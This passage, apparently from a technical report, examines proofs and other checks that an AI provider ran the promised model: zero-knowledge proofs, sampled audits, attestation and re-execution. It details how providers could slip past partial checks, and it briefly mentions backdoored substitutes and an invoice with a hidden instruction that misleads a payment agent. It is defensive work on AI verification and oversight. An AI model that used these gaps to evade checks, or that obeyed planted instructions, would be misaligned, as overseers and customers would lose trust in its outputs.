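Proving time grows faster than the length of the text because every token attends to all the tokens before it. Suppose attention takes 10% of the proving time at 1,024 tokens. At 16,384 tokens, attention takes 256 times as long and everything else takes 16 times as long. The whole proof then takes 40 times as long, and attention makes up almost two thirds of it. Proving time grows more slowly in models where many layers attend only to nearby tokens.

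A provider can't get around the limit by cutting a long conversation into pieces of 1,024 tokens and proving each one as a separate request. The model would process the second piece without seeing the first, so it would compute different logits. To fix this, the prover could commit to the keys and values from the first piece and prove that the second piece uses them. But the second proof must then cover attention to all the earlier tokens, so the attention work still grows with the square of the conversation's length.

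Hidden reasoning uses up the limit quickly. A model may write 5,000 tokens of reasoning before a 200-token answer. Because the answer depends on all of that reasoning, a full proof has to cover 5,200 tokens, 26 times as many as the customer sees. At 110 tokens per second, proving them would take 47 seconds of GPU time, if FlashProve accepted that many and the rate stayed the same.

Proving takes even longer for agents, because they call the model repeatedly with a growing history. The research firm SemiAnalysis tests hardware by replaying real coding sessions, in which most of each request comes from a cache of earlier results. The server therefore computes little more than the new tokens, but a prover that starts from scratch at every turn must process the whole history again. If an agent takes 50 turns and each adds 2,000 tokens, the server processes 100,000 tokens, while 50 separate proofs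 cover 2.55 million. At 110 tokens per second, those proofs would take 6.4 hours of GPU time, not counting the extra time attention takes as the history grows.

A single proof at the end of the session would cover just the 100,000 tokens and take about 15 minutes at the same rate. But the customer would have no proof of any step until the agent finished. The prover would also need enough memory for a text almost 100 times as long as FlashProve's limit.

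According to 孙, Anthropic imagines a provider proving that a model searched a software patch for at least a million tokens without finding a vulnerability. FlashProve could do this only if the search were split into nearly a thousand separate attempts that each fit in a 1,024-token request. A model that reads a large codebase and builds on its earlier findings would need a much longer context.

The 1,024-token limit is specific to FlashProve. Solberg's measurements with Sable go beyond it, and Attestable reports a window of about 16,000 tokens, which it calls a temporary limitation.

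### What more hardware can cut

Throughput grows almost in proportion to the number of GPUs, because each batch can be proved independently. At FlashProve's speed, a provider would need about 900 H100s to prove 100,000 tokens per second. Adding GPUs would not reduce the overhead, because each token would still take the same amount of GPU time to prove.

A provider with spare GPUs can also shorten the wait by not batching. If 24 GPUs each prove one request, all the proofs are ready after 59 seconds, compared with 221 seconds when one GPU proves them as a batch. But the 24 GPUs use 1,411 seconds of GPU time in total, more than six times as much as the batch.

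To get below 59 seconds, the provider has to split a single proof among several GPUs, as zkComposer and DeepProve do with other models. The steps that can't run in parallel limit the speedup. If those steps took 5 of the 59 seconds, 12 GPUs would need at least 9.5 seconds, and no number of GPUs could finish in less than 5.

A server with eight 80 GB GPUs could hold all of Maverick's weights and avoid copying them from the host. GPUs with more memory would also allow larger batches or longer texts, but by the formula above, even an unlimited batch would raise FlashProve's throughput by only about 30%.

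A GPU that is twice as fast at everything would halve the proving time but leave the overhead at 72 times, because ordinary inference would speed up just as much. Hardware reduces the overhead only if it speeds up the prover's work, such as field multiplication and hashing, more than it speeds up inference. Recent GPUs have mostly gained speed in low-precision matrix arithmetic, which helps inference far more than proving. If that continues and provers are not redesigned to use the low-precision circuits, the overhead could grow even as proving gets faster every year.

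Faster chips also don't change the number of committed values or the order of the challenges. Only a different protocol or model can do that, and Qu and colleagues changed both in zkGPT.

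## What is lost when the proof covers only part of the inference

A provider can also cut proving time by proving less. It might prove only some of the model's layers, a random selection of its operations, or one reply in a hundred. Such a proof can be valid, but it certifies a weaker statement.

For a model with 32 layers, the statement of a full proof is a chain of equations:

*h*₀ = Embed(*x*)

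*h*₁ = *f*₁(*h*₀, *W*₁), and so on up to *h*₃₂ = *f*₃₂(*h*₃₁, *W*₃₂)

*y* = Out(*h*₃₂)

Embed turns the prompt's tokens into rows of numbers, each *f* is one layer with its own weights, and Out computes the logits and picks the token. The provider keeps the *h* values secret. If the proof leaves out an equation, the provider can use any values that satisfy the remaining equations.

### Chosen layers

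Suppose the provider proves only the last equation. The certified statement is then:

There exist weights *W* that open Com(*W*), and values *h*, such that Out(*h*) = *y*.

The statement being proved no longer includes the prompt, so the provider can choose *h* freely. Suppose a model has three tokens in its vocabulary and *h* contains two numbers, *a* and *b*. The logit for "yes" is 2*a* + *b*, the logit for "no" is *a* + 2*b*, and the logit for "maybe" is −*a* − *b*. With *h* = (3, 1), "yes" has the highest logit, at 7 against 5 and −4. With *h* = (1, 3), "no" is highest at 7, and with *h* = (−1, −1), "maybe" is highest at 2. The provider can therefore produce a valid proof for any of the three answers, whatever the customer asked. In a real model, *h* contains thousands of numbers, and almost any token has the highest logit for some choice of them.

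A proof of the first ten layers has the opposite defect, because its statement does not include the reply. It shows that the provider processed the prompt correctly up to *h*₁₀, but the provider can attach the proof to any reply.

A proof that skips even one layer does not show that the reply was computed from the user's prompt. If the provider proves every layer except the twentieth, the proof covers 97% of the layers, but nothing connects the twentieth layer's output, *h*₂₀, to its input, *h*₁₉, so *h*₂₀ could come from a run on a different prompt.

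The same happens when a proof leaves out one type of operation in every layer. Liang and colleagues estimate that softmax takes more than half of the proving time, so a provider might want to skip proving it. But softmax determines how much each token draws on the tokens before it. If two earlier tokens have the values 10 and 20, a correct average lies between them, and the model's scores determine where. Without a proof of softmax, the provider could weight the values however it liked and get any number.

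### What linked commitments add

NanoZK proves each layer separately and links the proofs. The provider commits to the values at every boundary between layers. Each layer's proof has three public inputs: the commitment to the weights, the link for the layer's input values, and the link for its output values. The verifier checks that each layer's output link is the next layer's input link, that the first link matches the prompt, and that the last one matches the reply. In Wang's formal version, a link is a hash of the previous link, the commitment to the layer's values, and the layer's number, so a proof made for one position cannot be used at another.

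If the verifier checks every layer, the linked proofs are together almost as strong as a single full proof. They are slightly weaker because the errors from each layer add up. Wang puts the total error at about 3 × 10⁻³⁷ for 32 layers at 128-bit security. The proofs are small, about 83 kB for a model with 12 layers.

When the provider leaves a layer unproven, the links on either side of it only fix the layer's claimed input and output. The verifier has no evidence that the layer's computation produces that output from that input.

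Fixing the values is still useful because an auditor can choose which layers to check after the provider has published all the links. The provider then can't adapt its values to the choice. If exactly one of 32 layers is wrong and the auditor demands proofs for a random half, the auditor has a 50% chance of catching it. If the provider knows the choice in advance, it can take shortcuts only in the layers that won't be checked, and the chance falls to zero.

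When an audit can cover only some layers, Wang suggests choosing the ones that matter most. Wang ranks the layers by Fisher information, a measure of how strongly a model's predictions react to small changes in its parameters, averaged over each layer's parameters. On GPT-2, the ranking agreed closely with the damage that random noise did to the model, with a rank correlation of up to 0.916. The table shows the share of total sensitivity that half of the layers account for.

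| Model | Layers | Half chosen by ranking | Half chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 12 | 64.7% | 54.3% |
| TinyLLaMA | 22 | 86.0% | 79.3% |
| Phi-2 | 32 | 62.4% | 50.6% |

A random half should cover 50% on average, so the 79.3% for TinyLLaMA probably comes from a few lucky draws. The ranking's real advantage may be larger than the table shows.

These percentages come from small random changes to the weights, so they are not probabilities of catching a cheat. A provider that skips a layer's proof can replace that layer's output completely, which makes an insensitive layer as useful to a cheat as a sensitive one. Wang calls the ranking an efficiency tool and says that full soundness requires checking every layer. The auditor must also hide which layers are checked from the provider or accept that it will sometimes miss a cheat.

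An auditor can't easily keep the selection of layers secret from the provider if it depends on a ranking computed from the weights, because only the provider of a closed model has those weights. The auditor could give sensitive layers a higher chance of selection and use secret random numbers for the final draw, but would still need scores from someone who has the weights.

DSperse, a 2025 framework from Inference Labs, lets the user cut a model into segments called slices and prove only those where a proof seems most valuable, such as a final decision step. The proofs don't guarantee that the slices fit together. For that, and for any slice without a proof, the customer relies on audits, repeated runs by several parties or financial incentives.

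### Random operations

A verifier can also draw single operations at random. The provider first commits to the trace of the whole computation and only then learns which operations it has to prove. If a share *s* of the work is wrong, one check misses it with probability 1 − *s*, and *k* independent checks all miss it with probability

(1 − *s*)ᵏ

If half of the work is wrong, ten checks miss it about one time in a thousand. If only 1% is wrong, they miss it 90% of the time, and the verifier needs 299 checks to catch it with 95% probability.

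This formula applies to a single attempt. In a non-interactive proof, if the selected checks would expose wrong work, the provider can commit again and get a different selection. With ten checks and half of the work wrong, it would need about a thousand attempts to get a selection that misses all the errors.

Song limits FlashProve-Next's total error to 2⁻⁴⁰ over 2⁶⁴ attempts, so each attempt can succeed with a probability of at most 2⁻¹⁰⁴. When half of the work is wrong, each check halves the provider's chance of success, so 104 checks would be enough. Song uses 105, presumably to leave room for other sources of error.

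| Share of wrong work to catch | Chance that 10 checks miss it | Checks for an error of 2⁻⁴⁰, one attempt | Checks per pool in FlashProve-Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 40 | 105 |
| 30% | 2.8% | 78 | 205 |
| 20% | 10.7% | 125 | 327 |
| 10% | 34.9% | 264 | 691 |

FlashProve-Next has three pools, so the total ranges from 315 to 2,073 checks. An alternative mode takes the random selection from a source the provider doesn't control. This mode allows for 2³⁰ attempts and an error of 2⁻²⁰, which reduces the total to 153 checks. Song's 450-second proof for Qwen3-0.6B used this weaker setting.

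Separate pools are necessary because generating the reply can be a small part of the computation. With a 10,000-token prompt and 500 generated tokens, generation is only about 5% of the computation. If a provider used a cheaper model for all of the generation, 105 checks drawn from a single pool would catch it in 99.5% of attempts, but the provider would need only about 220 attempts, on average, to pass once. Generation therefore gets its own pool, where the same substitution makes all of the work wrong.

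The verifier also must know how much each operation counts. Song fixes these weightings in the published model identifier, because a provider that could set them for each proof might give almost no weight to the operations it skipped.

### Wrong work below the threshold

The statement that FlashProve-Next certifies, apart from the small chance of error, is roughly:

The provider has a trace for this reply in which less than a fraction σ of the work in each pool is wrong and less than a fraction ρ of the tokens break the sampling rule.

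Both thresholds are 50% by default, so a provider can get just under half of the work in a pool wrong in every reply and still have its proofs accepted.

Song chose the default with ordinary ways of saving money in mind, which tend to affect most of the computation. Sending a request to a cheaper model makes practically every operation wrong. In Song's measurements, rounding the inputs to all matrix products more coarsely made 68% of the computation wrong. That figure rises to 100% under Song's accounting rule, which also counts an operation as wrong if there is an error in a closely connected operation up to three steps away. A provider that stays below the threshold by mixing two models has to keep both in memory and saves at most half the cost.

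The accounting also has gaps. Song estimates that a trace built to satisfy these checks could avoid about 70% of the work on the prompt, with only about 4% of the computation counted as wrong. Nobody has measured how good the resulting replies would be. Song considers such traces exotic and excludes them from the guarantee. The guarantee also excludes small changes to a reply made by a provider that has done all the work.

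A small change to a reply can matter more to a customer than a provider's large savings on computation, and random checks can miss it. If a provider removes the word "not" from a 500-token reply, it breaks the sampling rule at perhaps one token. A pool of 105 checks would find that token about 19% of the time, and the provider could try again. In a 20-token reply, the default threshold allows nine wrong tokens, enough to reverse almost any answer. Random checks give useful protection against a provider that skimps on computation, but a customer worried that someone wants to change a particular answer needs a proof that covers every token.

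### Random paths through a committed trace

FlashProve-Next still builds a zero-knowledge proof about each operation it samples. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, drop that too. Their provider commits to the trace with a hash tree and then reveals the values that the client asks to see. On Llama-2-7B, committing to the trace takes 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds to produce a zkLLM proof. (The gap to newer full proofs such as FlashProve's is smaller.)

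The client checks a path from the reply back to the prompt:

1. It picks a random number in the model's output, and the provider reveals that number and all the values in the previous layer that feed into it.
2. The client recomputes the number from those values and the committed weights, and rejects if the result differs.
3. It picks one of the revealed values at random and repeats the check for that value, one layer further back.
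4. It accepts if every check passes and the path ends at the real prompt.

For example, suppose a network has inputs 1 and 2, two middle values and one output. The committed weights give middle values of 1 + 2 = 3 and 2 × 1 + 2 = 4. The output is twice the first middle value plus the second, which is 10. The provider claims an output of 14 and middle values of 5 and 4. The client first checks the output against the claimed middle values, and this check passes because 2 × 5 + 4 = 14. If the client then picks the 5 to check, it computes 3 instead and rejects the output. If it picks the 4, that value is correct and it accepts. One path misses this false output half of the time, and ten paths miss it about once in a thousand times.

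Anchuri and colleagues first considered checking single values at random places in the trace. In their experiments, the values from a substitute model usually conflicted with the real weights only in late layers, so a check in an early layer tended to pass. If the conflicts are only in the last 4 of 32 layers, a single random check has a one in eight chance of landing there, while every path passes through all four. A path also ends at the prompt, the only part of the trace the provider can't change.

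### The assumption behind the path checks

A path covers a tiny fraction of the trace, so the method works only if false replies leave conflicts in many places. Anchuri and colleagues assume that if two models give substantially different outputs, many values in one model's trace can't be reproduced with the other model's weights. They call this assumption trace separation and use it to derive other-model soundness, which means that the client detects a provider that used a model that behaves substantially differently from the promised one.

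Part of the support for this comes from earlier research on comparing neural networks, according to which two models whose outputs differ must also differ in their internal values "at some layer". The protocol needs more than that, because a random path could easily miss a difference at a single layer or in a few values. In the small example above, one conflicting value made the client accept half of the time. If only one value conflicts in a layer of 4,096, a path would find it one time in 4,096.

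The rest of the support is experimental. Anchuri and colleagues tried the path test on ResNet-18-type image classifiers and Llama-2-7B, and it always separated models with very different behaviour. They infer that the probability of failure is negligible, but no practical number of trials can establish that in the cryptographic sense.

The assumption doesn't help with substitutes that behave almost like the real model. For example, Cai and colleagues could not tell copies with 8-bit weights from the originals by their text. An older version of the same model, or one with a hidden trigger that rarely comes up, may also be too similar. These are among the substitutions a customer has most reason to suspect, because they save money or hide something without visibly spoiling the replies. A very different model can also happen to agree with the real one on a particular prompt, though the customer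 may not mind that.

A provider could also construct a trace that comes from no model at all. The trace would need the correct prompt, a false output and intermediate values consistent with the real weights along most paths. Anchuri and colleagues conjecture that constructing one is hard. They tried gradient descent, inverse transformations and swapping logits, and none produced a trace that escaped detection. These failures are weak evidence that an attacker with more time and a better idea would also fail, so the protocol's security against arbitrary cheating rests on a conjecture.

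They recommend it mainly for audits with many queries and for providers that face penalties. If a substitution saves the provider one cent and the client detects it 10% of the time, a penalty of more than about ten cents per detection makes cheating unprofitable on average. The protocol isn't zero knowledge, because the provider reveals parts of the trace and the weights. Closed models would need an additional layer of protection, which would take more time.

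The same paper has a version for two competing providers, which assumes that at least one is honest. When their replies differ, the client has them narrow down the step where their computations diverge, then checks that step itself. The number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the model's size, so a computation with a billion steps would take about 30 rounds. This version doesn't depend on trace separation, but the client has to pay for two runs and trust that the providers aren't colluding.

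### One output token

Anthropic's announcement describes proofs "that each response was produced by that model", but by default a FlashProve proof checks only one output token. In the main test in the technical report, according to 孙, this was the first token after the prompt. The computation behind that token is fully proven, so the proof has no gap of the kind described above. But its statement is short:

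The committed model, run on *x*, ranks *y*₁ first.

Proving only the first token of a 500-token reply leaves the other 499 uncovered. Suppose a customer asks whether a contract allows early termination, and the reply begins with "The". Almost any model might begin that way, and the proof is equally valid whether the rest of the reply says the contract allows it or forbids it. A first token such as "Yes" carries more information, but the proof still doesn't cover any conditions that follow.

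The provider gains little money by exploiting a proof that covers only the first token, since producing the proof takes much more GPU time than running the model. The gap matters more for tampering, because an intruder can change the tenth word of a reply and leave the first token and its proof intact.

A customer could cover the whole reply with a separate proof for each token, each including the text before that token. At FlashProve's speed, proving 500 tokens this way would take about eight hours of GPU time one at a time, or about 77 minutes in batches of 24. FlashProve's optional policy checks all the tokens in one proof, in about the same time as a single token, so a customer who needs a proof of the whole reply would do better to ask for that policy.

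The optional policy is looser at each position, though, and this adds up over a long reply. If the check accepted two tokens at every position, 2⁵⁰⁰ different 500-token replies would pass. Most would be harmless variations, but some could change the meaning. Neither policy can fully cover a reply that doesn't fit in FlashProve's 1,024-token window along with its prompt. With a 200-token prompt, everything after the 824th token of the reply remains unproven.

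### A sample of replies

An auditor can ask for full proofs of only some replies. The certified statement is then a list:

Replies number 17, 204, 391 and so on follow from the committed weights on their prompts.

The audit provides at most statistical evidence about the replies it doesn't check. If the auditor picks 1% of replies at random and the provider used a cheaper model for *n* replies, the audit misses all *n* substitutions with probability 0.99ⁿ.

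| Substituted replies | Chance that the audit catches at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 50 | 39% |
| 300 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% |

The chance that an audit catches a substitution depends on how many replies the provider substitutes and hardly at all on how many it sends in total. For a service that sends a million replies a day, 300 substitutions are 0.03% of the traffic, so auditing 1% of replies is likely to catch routine cost-cutting. Auditing 1% also reduces the proving overhead a hundredfold, from about 72 times the GPU time of prefill to 0.72 times.

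The same audit does little for a customer who depends on a single reply. If a hospital asks a model about one patient's dose and the provider substitutes another model for that reply alone, the audit has a 1% chance of detecting it. The 9,999 valid proofs for other replies that day don't show which model answered the question about the dose, so the hospital needs a proof of that particular reply.

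The auditor has to draw the sample after the provider has committed to its replies. If the provider knows that every hundredth reply will need a proof, it can run the advertised model for those and a cheaper one for the rest. The auditor also has to treat a missing proof as a failure. If the auditor excuses missing proofs for 1% of the selected replies, a provider that uses the cheaper model for 1% of its traffic can blame the missing proofs on technical faults.

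An auditor can sample both replies and operations, but the probabilities multiply. If the auditor selects 1% of replies and its spot checks catch a substituted one half the time, each substitution has a 0.5% chance of being caught. The chance of catching at least one then reaches 95% after 598 substitutions, compared with 299 if the checks caught every substituted reply selected.

### The model without its prompt template or filters

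A proof can cover every layer and every output token and still leave out what surrounds the model. The most serious omission is a hidden system prompt that the statement doesn't fix:

There exists a text *u* such that the committed model, run on *u* followed by *x*, gives *y*.

Language models follow instructions, so *u* could contain an instruction to give a particular answer. For almost any reply, there is therefore some *u* that would produce it, and the statement is nearly as weak as the one about the last layer. Solberg requires the provider to reveal *u*, and Song requires it to commit to *u* in advance. Either requirement removes the provider's freedom to choose *u* to fit the reply.

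A chat service wraps messages in a prompt template, which uses special tokens to mark which text comes from the operator, the customer, a tool or the model. If the proof begins with a finished sequence of tokens and nobody checks how the provider assembled it, the customer's words could appear in the wrong role. For example, if a customer's guess is marked as the model's own earlier conclusion, the output may well support it. FlashProve-Next includes the assembly in the statement being proved. It splits each type of text into tokens separately, and only the template can produce the special tokens, so a customer can't imitate them by typing similar text.

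A proof that checks only the visible answer shows that the committed model produced it from the prompt and some hidden reasoning text. A smaller model could have written that reasoning, or the provider could have edited it. To rule this out, the proof has to check that the committed model produced the reasoning tokens as well as the visible answer.

In NanoZK, the provider can also keep the prompt secret from an auditor and share only a commitment to it. The auditor then learns that the reply belongs to some prompt with that commitment, but needs the customer's help to confirm which one.

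A proof that leaves out the filter shows only that the main model produced *y*, so an evaluation of the model and filter together may not apply to a later reply. Suppose the model gives dangerous answers to 5% of an evaluator's test prompts and the filter blocks 90% of those answers, so the evaluator reports a rate of 0.5%. If the provider later switches the filter off, the rate returns to 5%, but customers still receive valid proofs for the same committed weights.

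## Choosing a method when the proof arrives too late

FlashProve takes 59 seconds to prove a single 1,024-token request, and checking the proof takes another 17, so the customer waits at least 76 seconds. Whether that is too long depends on what the customer does with the reply and whether they can undo it.

### Three decisions

Suppose a company lets an AI agent pay its suppliers, and each payment has to clear within five seconds. A single undetected model substitution could cost the company the whole payment, because instant transfers are hard to reverse. The company should check the proof before paying, but the proof won't be ready in time. If the proof fails a minute later, that may help the company claim damages, but it won't reverse the payment.

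The company could hold every payment above $1,000 for two minutes so that a proof can arrive first. A smaller payment can lose at most $1,000. This works only if the agent's history fits into FlashProve's 1,024 tokens, which it often won't. Ordinary software should also check that the supplier is on an approved list and that the amount matches an order. These checks take milliseconds and, unlike a proof, can stop a fake invoice that fools the right model.

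Now suppose a hospital pharmacist asks a model to check a dose and can wait ten minutes. One wrong dose can kill a patient, so the pharmacist needs a proof of every token in this particular reply before the patient gets the medicine. The proof arrives in time, after 76 seconds if the provider proves the request alone or about four minutes in a batch of 24. If an H100 rents for $3 an hour, the proof costs only about 5 cents of GPU time if proved alone and less than 1 cent in a batch.

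Input length is a bigger problem. A full patient record won't fit into 1,024 tokens, although a short request with the patient's age, weight, kidney function and other medicines might. A lawyer who asks whether a 40-page contract allows early termination can't shorten the input so easily, and needs either a proof system that accepts longer inputs or a different method. The pharmacist and the lawyer should also decide in advance what to do if no proof arrives. The pharmacist, for example, could work out the dose without the model.

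In the third case, an insurer must use an approved model to sort claims, and a regulator reviews a million of its decisions six weeks later. Substituting another model once could wrongly deny a person's claim, but the insurer can reopen it, and the regulator is mainly looking for a pattern. Proving a random sample of the decisions afterward is therefore enough. Proving 10,000 replies would take about 26 hours on one GPU and cost roughly $80 at the same rental price.

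The provider has to prepare for such a review from the first day. It must keep the exact tokens of every request, including hidden instructions, along with the nonces. The tokens for a million requests of 1,024 tokens each take up only about 4 GB. The provider must also keep the weights and the random values behind the commitment, because without them nobody can prove a reply from a retired model. It should publish a hash of each day's records on the same day. Otherwise it could replace bad records with fresh replies from the approved model before the regulator draws the sample.

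### Hardware attestation

Attestation can give the customer evidence before they send a prompt. The server's processor holds a secret key that its maker can vouch for. The hardware hashes the software that the server loads, then signs the hash together with a random number from the customer. The customer verifies the signature and compares the hash with the one published for the expected software. That software must also check the weights, as Tinfoil's does.

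Auditors can also use the same evidence later. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes public logs that keep the certificates and code changes, so an auditor can check what ran on a given day. Miller also reports that OpenAI is testing inference on protected machines of this kind.

Measurements of the slowdown vary widely. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) found that throughput on H100 GPUs fell by 4% to 8%. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) measured losses of 17.7% and 21.1% on two models. On the newer B200, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports a loss of 1% to 3% with careful configuration and 30% to 40% with standard software. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, so an independent measurement of the lower figure would be useful.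 Even with a 40% loss, serving the same traffic takes only 67% more GPUs, far less than a full proof requires.

The customer has to trust the server's physical security as well as the chip maker's keys and firmware. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) showed that a person with physical access can forge the attestation evidence of Intel's TDX, the technology used in both 2026 benchmarks. A provider that owns its servers has that access, so attestation is weakest against a dishonest provider of this kind. It gives better protection against a dishonest reseller that rents machines in someone else's data centre.

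Even genuine attestation evidence may come from a different machine than the one that answers. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports on research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, in which an attacker could redirect a customer's connection so that the customer would verify a legitimate machine and then send data to a compromised server. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the evidence to the connection, and none prevented this.

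These weaknesses can't be expressed as an error rate. A proof system's designer can calculate an error bound such as 2⁻⁴⁰, but the chance that an attestation is false depends on whether someone has broken that particular hardware. Song adds that the method ties a service to certain GPUs and doesn't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips.

### Re-execution by a party that holds the weights

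Someone who has the weights can check a reply by running the model again and comparing the results. Since the reply already exists, this takes a single prefill pass. With the GPU time of one FlashProve proof, a verifier could recheck about 72 replies. Because of rounding, two honest runs rarely agree exactly, which makes the comparison difficult.

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by comparing only large numbers, which rounding disturbs least. For every 32 new tokens, the provider records the 128 largest values in the model's last hidden layer and packs them into 258 bytes. The verifier recomputes the layer and accepts if the values are close enough. On Llama-2-13B, recording took 0.26 milliseconds per token and checking took 81 milliseconds. In the tests, TOPLOC accepted every honest run and rejected every run that it should have rejected for using a substitute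 model, an altered prompt or reduced precision. Ong and colleagues did not test compressed keys and values, and they expect small prompt changes or light retraining to be much harder to detect.

TOPLOC also fails to detect a simple trick. A provider can generate the reply with a small model, then run the advertised model over the finished text once to get values that pass the check.

To address this problem, *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) also checks how the provider picked each token. The provider and the verifier share a random seed, which fixes the random number added to each logit before the model picks the token with the highest sum. Suppose "yes" has a logit of 2.0 and "no" has 1.5, and the seed gives them 0.1 and 0.8. The sums are 2.1 and 2.3, so the reply should say "no". If it says "yes", the verifier records a gap of 0.2. Rounding causes a few small gaps, while a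 different model causes more and larger ones.

In the tests, more than 98% of tokens from honest runs matched exactly. DiFR separated 4-bit copies from the real model almost perfectly after 300 tokens (above 0.999, where 1 is perfect, with false alarms limited to 1%). It typically needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect keys and values rounded to 8 bits. When the provider and the verifier used different GPUs, the standard score could not reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 on Qwen3-30B-A3B, though a different way of combining the gaps could.

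A method that averages over thousands of tokens tests a whole batch of replies, so it would probably miss one substituted payment instruction among many honest replies. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, about ten of every thousand honest batches look suspicious, so a single alarm can't justify a penalty. A second version of DiFR compares compressed internal values and detects a 4-bit copy after two tokens, but like TOPLOC, it doesn't check how the provider chose the tokens.

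Customers can use these methods when the weights are public. They could start with temperature-zero requests, which need no shared seed, but Karvonen and colleagues warn that a provider could serve the real model only for those requests. For a closed model, the customer has to trust an evaluator who holds the weights, the hidden instructions and the seed, and the provider has to trust that evaluator not to leak them. Providers also have a reason to re-execute their own replies, which is to catch bugs. Karvonen and colleagues cite one at Anthropic that kept the most likely tokens from being chosen and went undetected for weeks.

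### Disputes between replicas, and receipts

In Verde, a system from the company Gensyn, several independent computers run the same request. If their results differ, a referee finds and recomputes the disputed step, much as in the two-provider protocol of Anchuri and colleagues. The customer has to trust that at least one of the computers is run honestly.

Honest replicas must also agree bit for bit, or every request would end in a dispute. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which 1,000 identical requests to a Qwen model produced 80 different replies, even though the model always took the most likely token. Verde avoids these differences by fixing the order of floating-point operations. Verde suits open models, which anyone can host. If only one company has the weights, that company runs all the replicas and can make them return the same false result.

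A signed receipt takes almost no computing time, but the customer has to trust the provider completely. If someone later asks for a proof, the provider can't deny having sent the reply as long as the receipt contains the time, the weight commitment, and hashes of the prompt and reply.

| Method | Whom the customer has to trust | Extra GPU time | When the evidence is ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware attestation | The chip maker, and everyone who can physically reach the server | 1% to 67% | Before the prompt |
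| Re-execution | Whoever holds the weights and reruns the model | About one prefill pass per reply checked | Soon after the reply |
| Replica disputes | At least one replica | 100% for a second replica | When the replicas finish, or after the dispute |
| Signed receipt | The provider | Almost none | With the reply |
| Full proof | The authors of the verifier program and the source of the commitment | About 72 times prefill | After one to several minutes |

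For the payment agent, only attestation and receipts are sure to meet the five-second limit. Re-execution might also meet it for a short request if the evaluator keeps the model loaded, but the evidence from a few dozen tokens would be weak.

### A proving budget

Suppose a service uses 100 GPU-hours a day for ordinary inference and proving has an overhead of 72.

| Replies proven | GPU-hours for proofs | Total GPU-hours |
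|---|---|---|
| All | 7,200 | 7,300 |
| 1 in 10 | 720 | 820 |
| 1 in 72 | 100 | 200 |
| 1 in 100 | 72 | 172 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 7.2 | 107.2 |

At an overhead of 72 times, proving one reply in 72 doubles the bill, and proving 1% of replies adds 72% to it. If the overhead is closer to 30 times once decoding is included, proving 1% adds 30%.

Instead of selecting every reply at random, the provider could prove 0.5% of replies at random and another 0.5% that customers consider important, for the same 72%. Customers should ask for those proofs only after they have the reply, so that the provider can't reserve the real model for important requests.

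Proving only part of each reply can save less time than expected. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) commits to a whole run of Llama-2-70B and proves 5 of its 163 pieces. Committing and proving took 21 minutes, but running the integer model to get the intermediate values had already taken 13.5 hours. Checking five random pieces would also miss a single faulty piece 97% of the time. According to Song, the prototype isn't zero knowledge.

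### Acting at once and proving later

The company with the payment agent can combine several methods. It checks the server's attestation before sending the request, and the provider returns a signed receipt with the reply. The payment goes out immediately. The receipts go into a public log, and every hour a public random draw selects 1% of them. The provider must then prove within ten minutes that the committed model produced the corresponding replies, or lose a deposit.

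This arrangement doesn't protect a payment if the attestation is false. The draw has a 99% chance of not selecting the payment, and even if it does select it, the money may have left the account an hour earlier. The deposit discourages a provider from diverting only small payments. With a deposit of $1 million and a 1% chance of selection, a provider that cheats would lose $10,000 on average, so it would still profit from diverting a $50,000 payment. The company should hold larger payments until a proof arrives. An intruder in the provider's systems has no deposit to lose, so against intruders the company depends on its payment limit and on noticing the theft quickly.

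Attestation and proofs fail for different reasons, so forging an attestation doesn't help anyone forge a proof. But they share some gaps. For example, if a supplier hides an instruction to the agent in an invoice, the right model on the right server may obey it, and both checks will still pass. The provider also needs to run the model with the same arithmetic that the proof uses, or it could lose its deposit over a rounding difference.

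Another combination for closed models is to have an evaluator with the weights re-execute every reply, and have the provider make a full proof only when the evaluator and provider disagree. Re-execution takes about as much GPU time as prefill. If one reply in 10,000 leads to a dispute, the proofs add less than 1% overhead. A court can check the disputed reply without seeing the weights or relying on the evaluator's word. The customer still relies on the evaluator for the replies the evaluator approves.

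### Checking that chips serve only approved models

A regulator that allows only approved models has to check the replies a provider declares and make sure the provider's chips do nothing else. Proofs are well suited to checking the declared replies. The regulator publishes a list of commitments to approved models' weights, and the provider proves that each sampled reply was computed with weights that match one of them. The check requires the prompt and the reply, so the regulator would read private conversations unless the provider also hid them behind commitments, as NanoZK can do for the prompt.

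Operators can still use an approved model for forbidden work. For example, they could have it write training data for an unapproved model, and every output would come with a valid proof. A rule about which model may run therefore has to be paired with a rule about what operators may use it for.

Computation that nobody offers to prove is harder to account for. A regulator might try to estimate it by comparing the number of proven tokens with the number the chips could have produced. Suppose an operator with 10,000 GPUs serves 1.25 million tokens per second, or 125 per GPU, and says that the chips are fully occupied. That is plausible for a service that gives each user very fast replies. But insideHPC reported that a Blackwell GPU running Maverick produced 9,000 tokens per second when set up for many users. At that rate, 139 GPUs could serve all the tokens, leaving 9,861 free to train something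 else. Measuring how fast customers get their replies would narrow the estimate, but not enough to account for every chip.

Proving makes it harder for the regulator to account for the operator's chips, because it keeps many of them busy with work other than inference. Even if the operator proves only 1% of replies, about 42% of its GPU time goes to the proofs, and the regulator has to confirm that those chips are running the prover.

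A complete account starts with an inventory of the chips. The regulator then needs records of what each chip was doing at any given time, and the operator must not be able to rewrite them. Unexplained time has to count against the operator. Attestation could supply some of these records. If every chip in the inventory had to send a signed report each minute, a missing report would be visible, unlike a missing proof. But the operator has physical control of the chips, as De Meulemeester and colleagues did when they forged the evidence. Network taps and checks on the chips' memory would give the regulator evidence that doesn't depend on the chip's own signature. To find data centres it doesn't know about, the regulator needs other evidence, such as chip sales, electricity use and satellite images.

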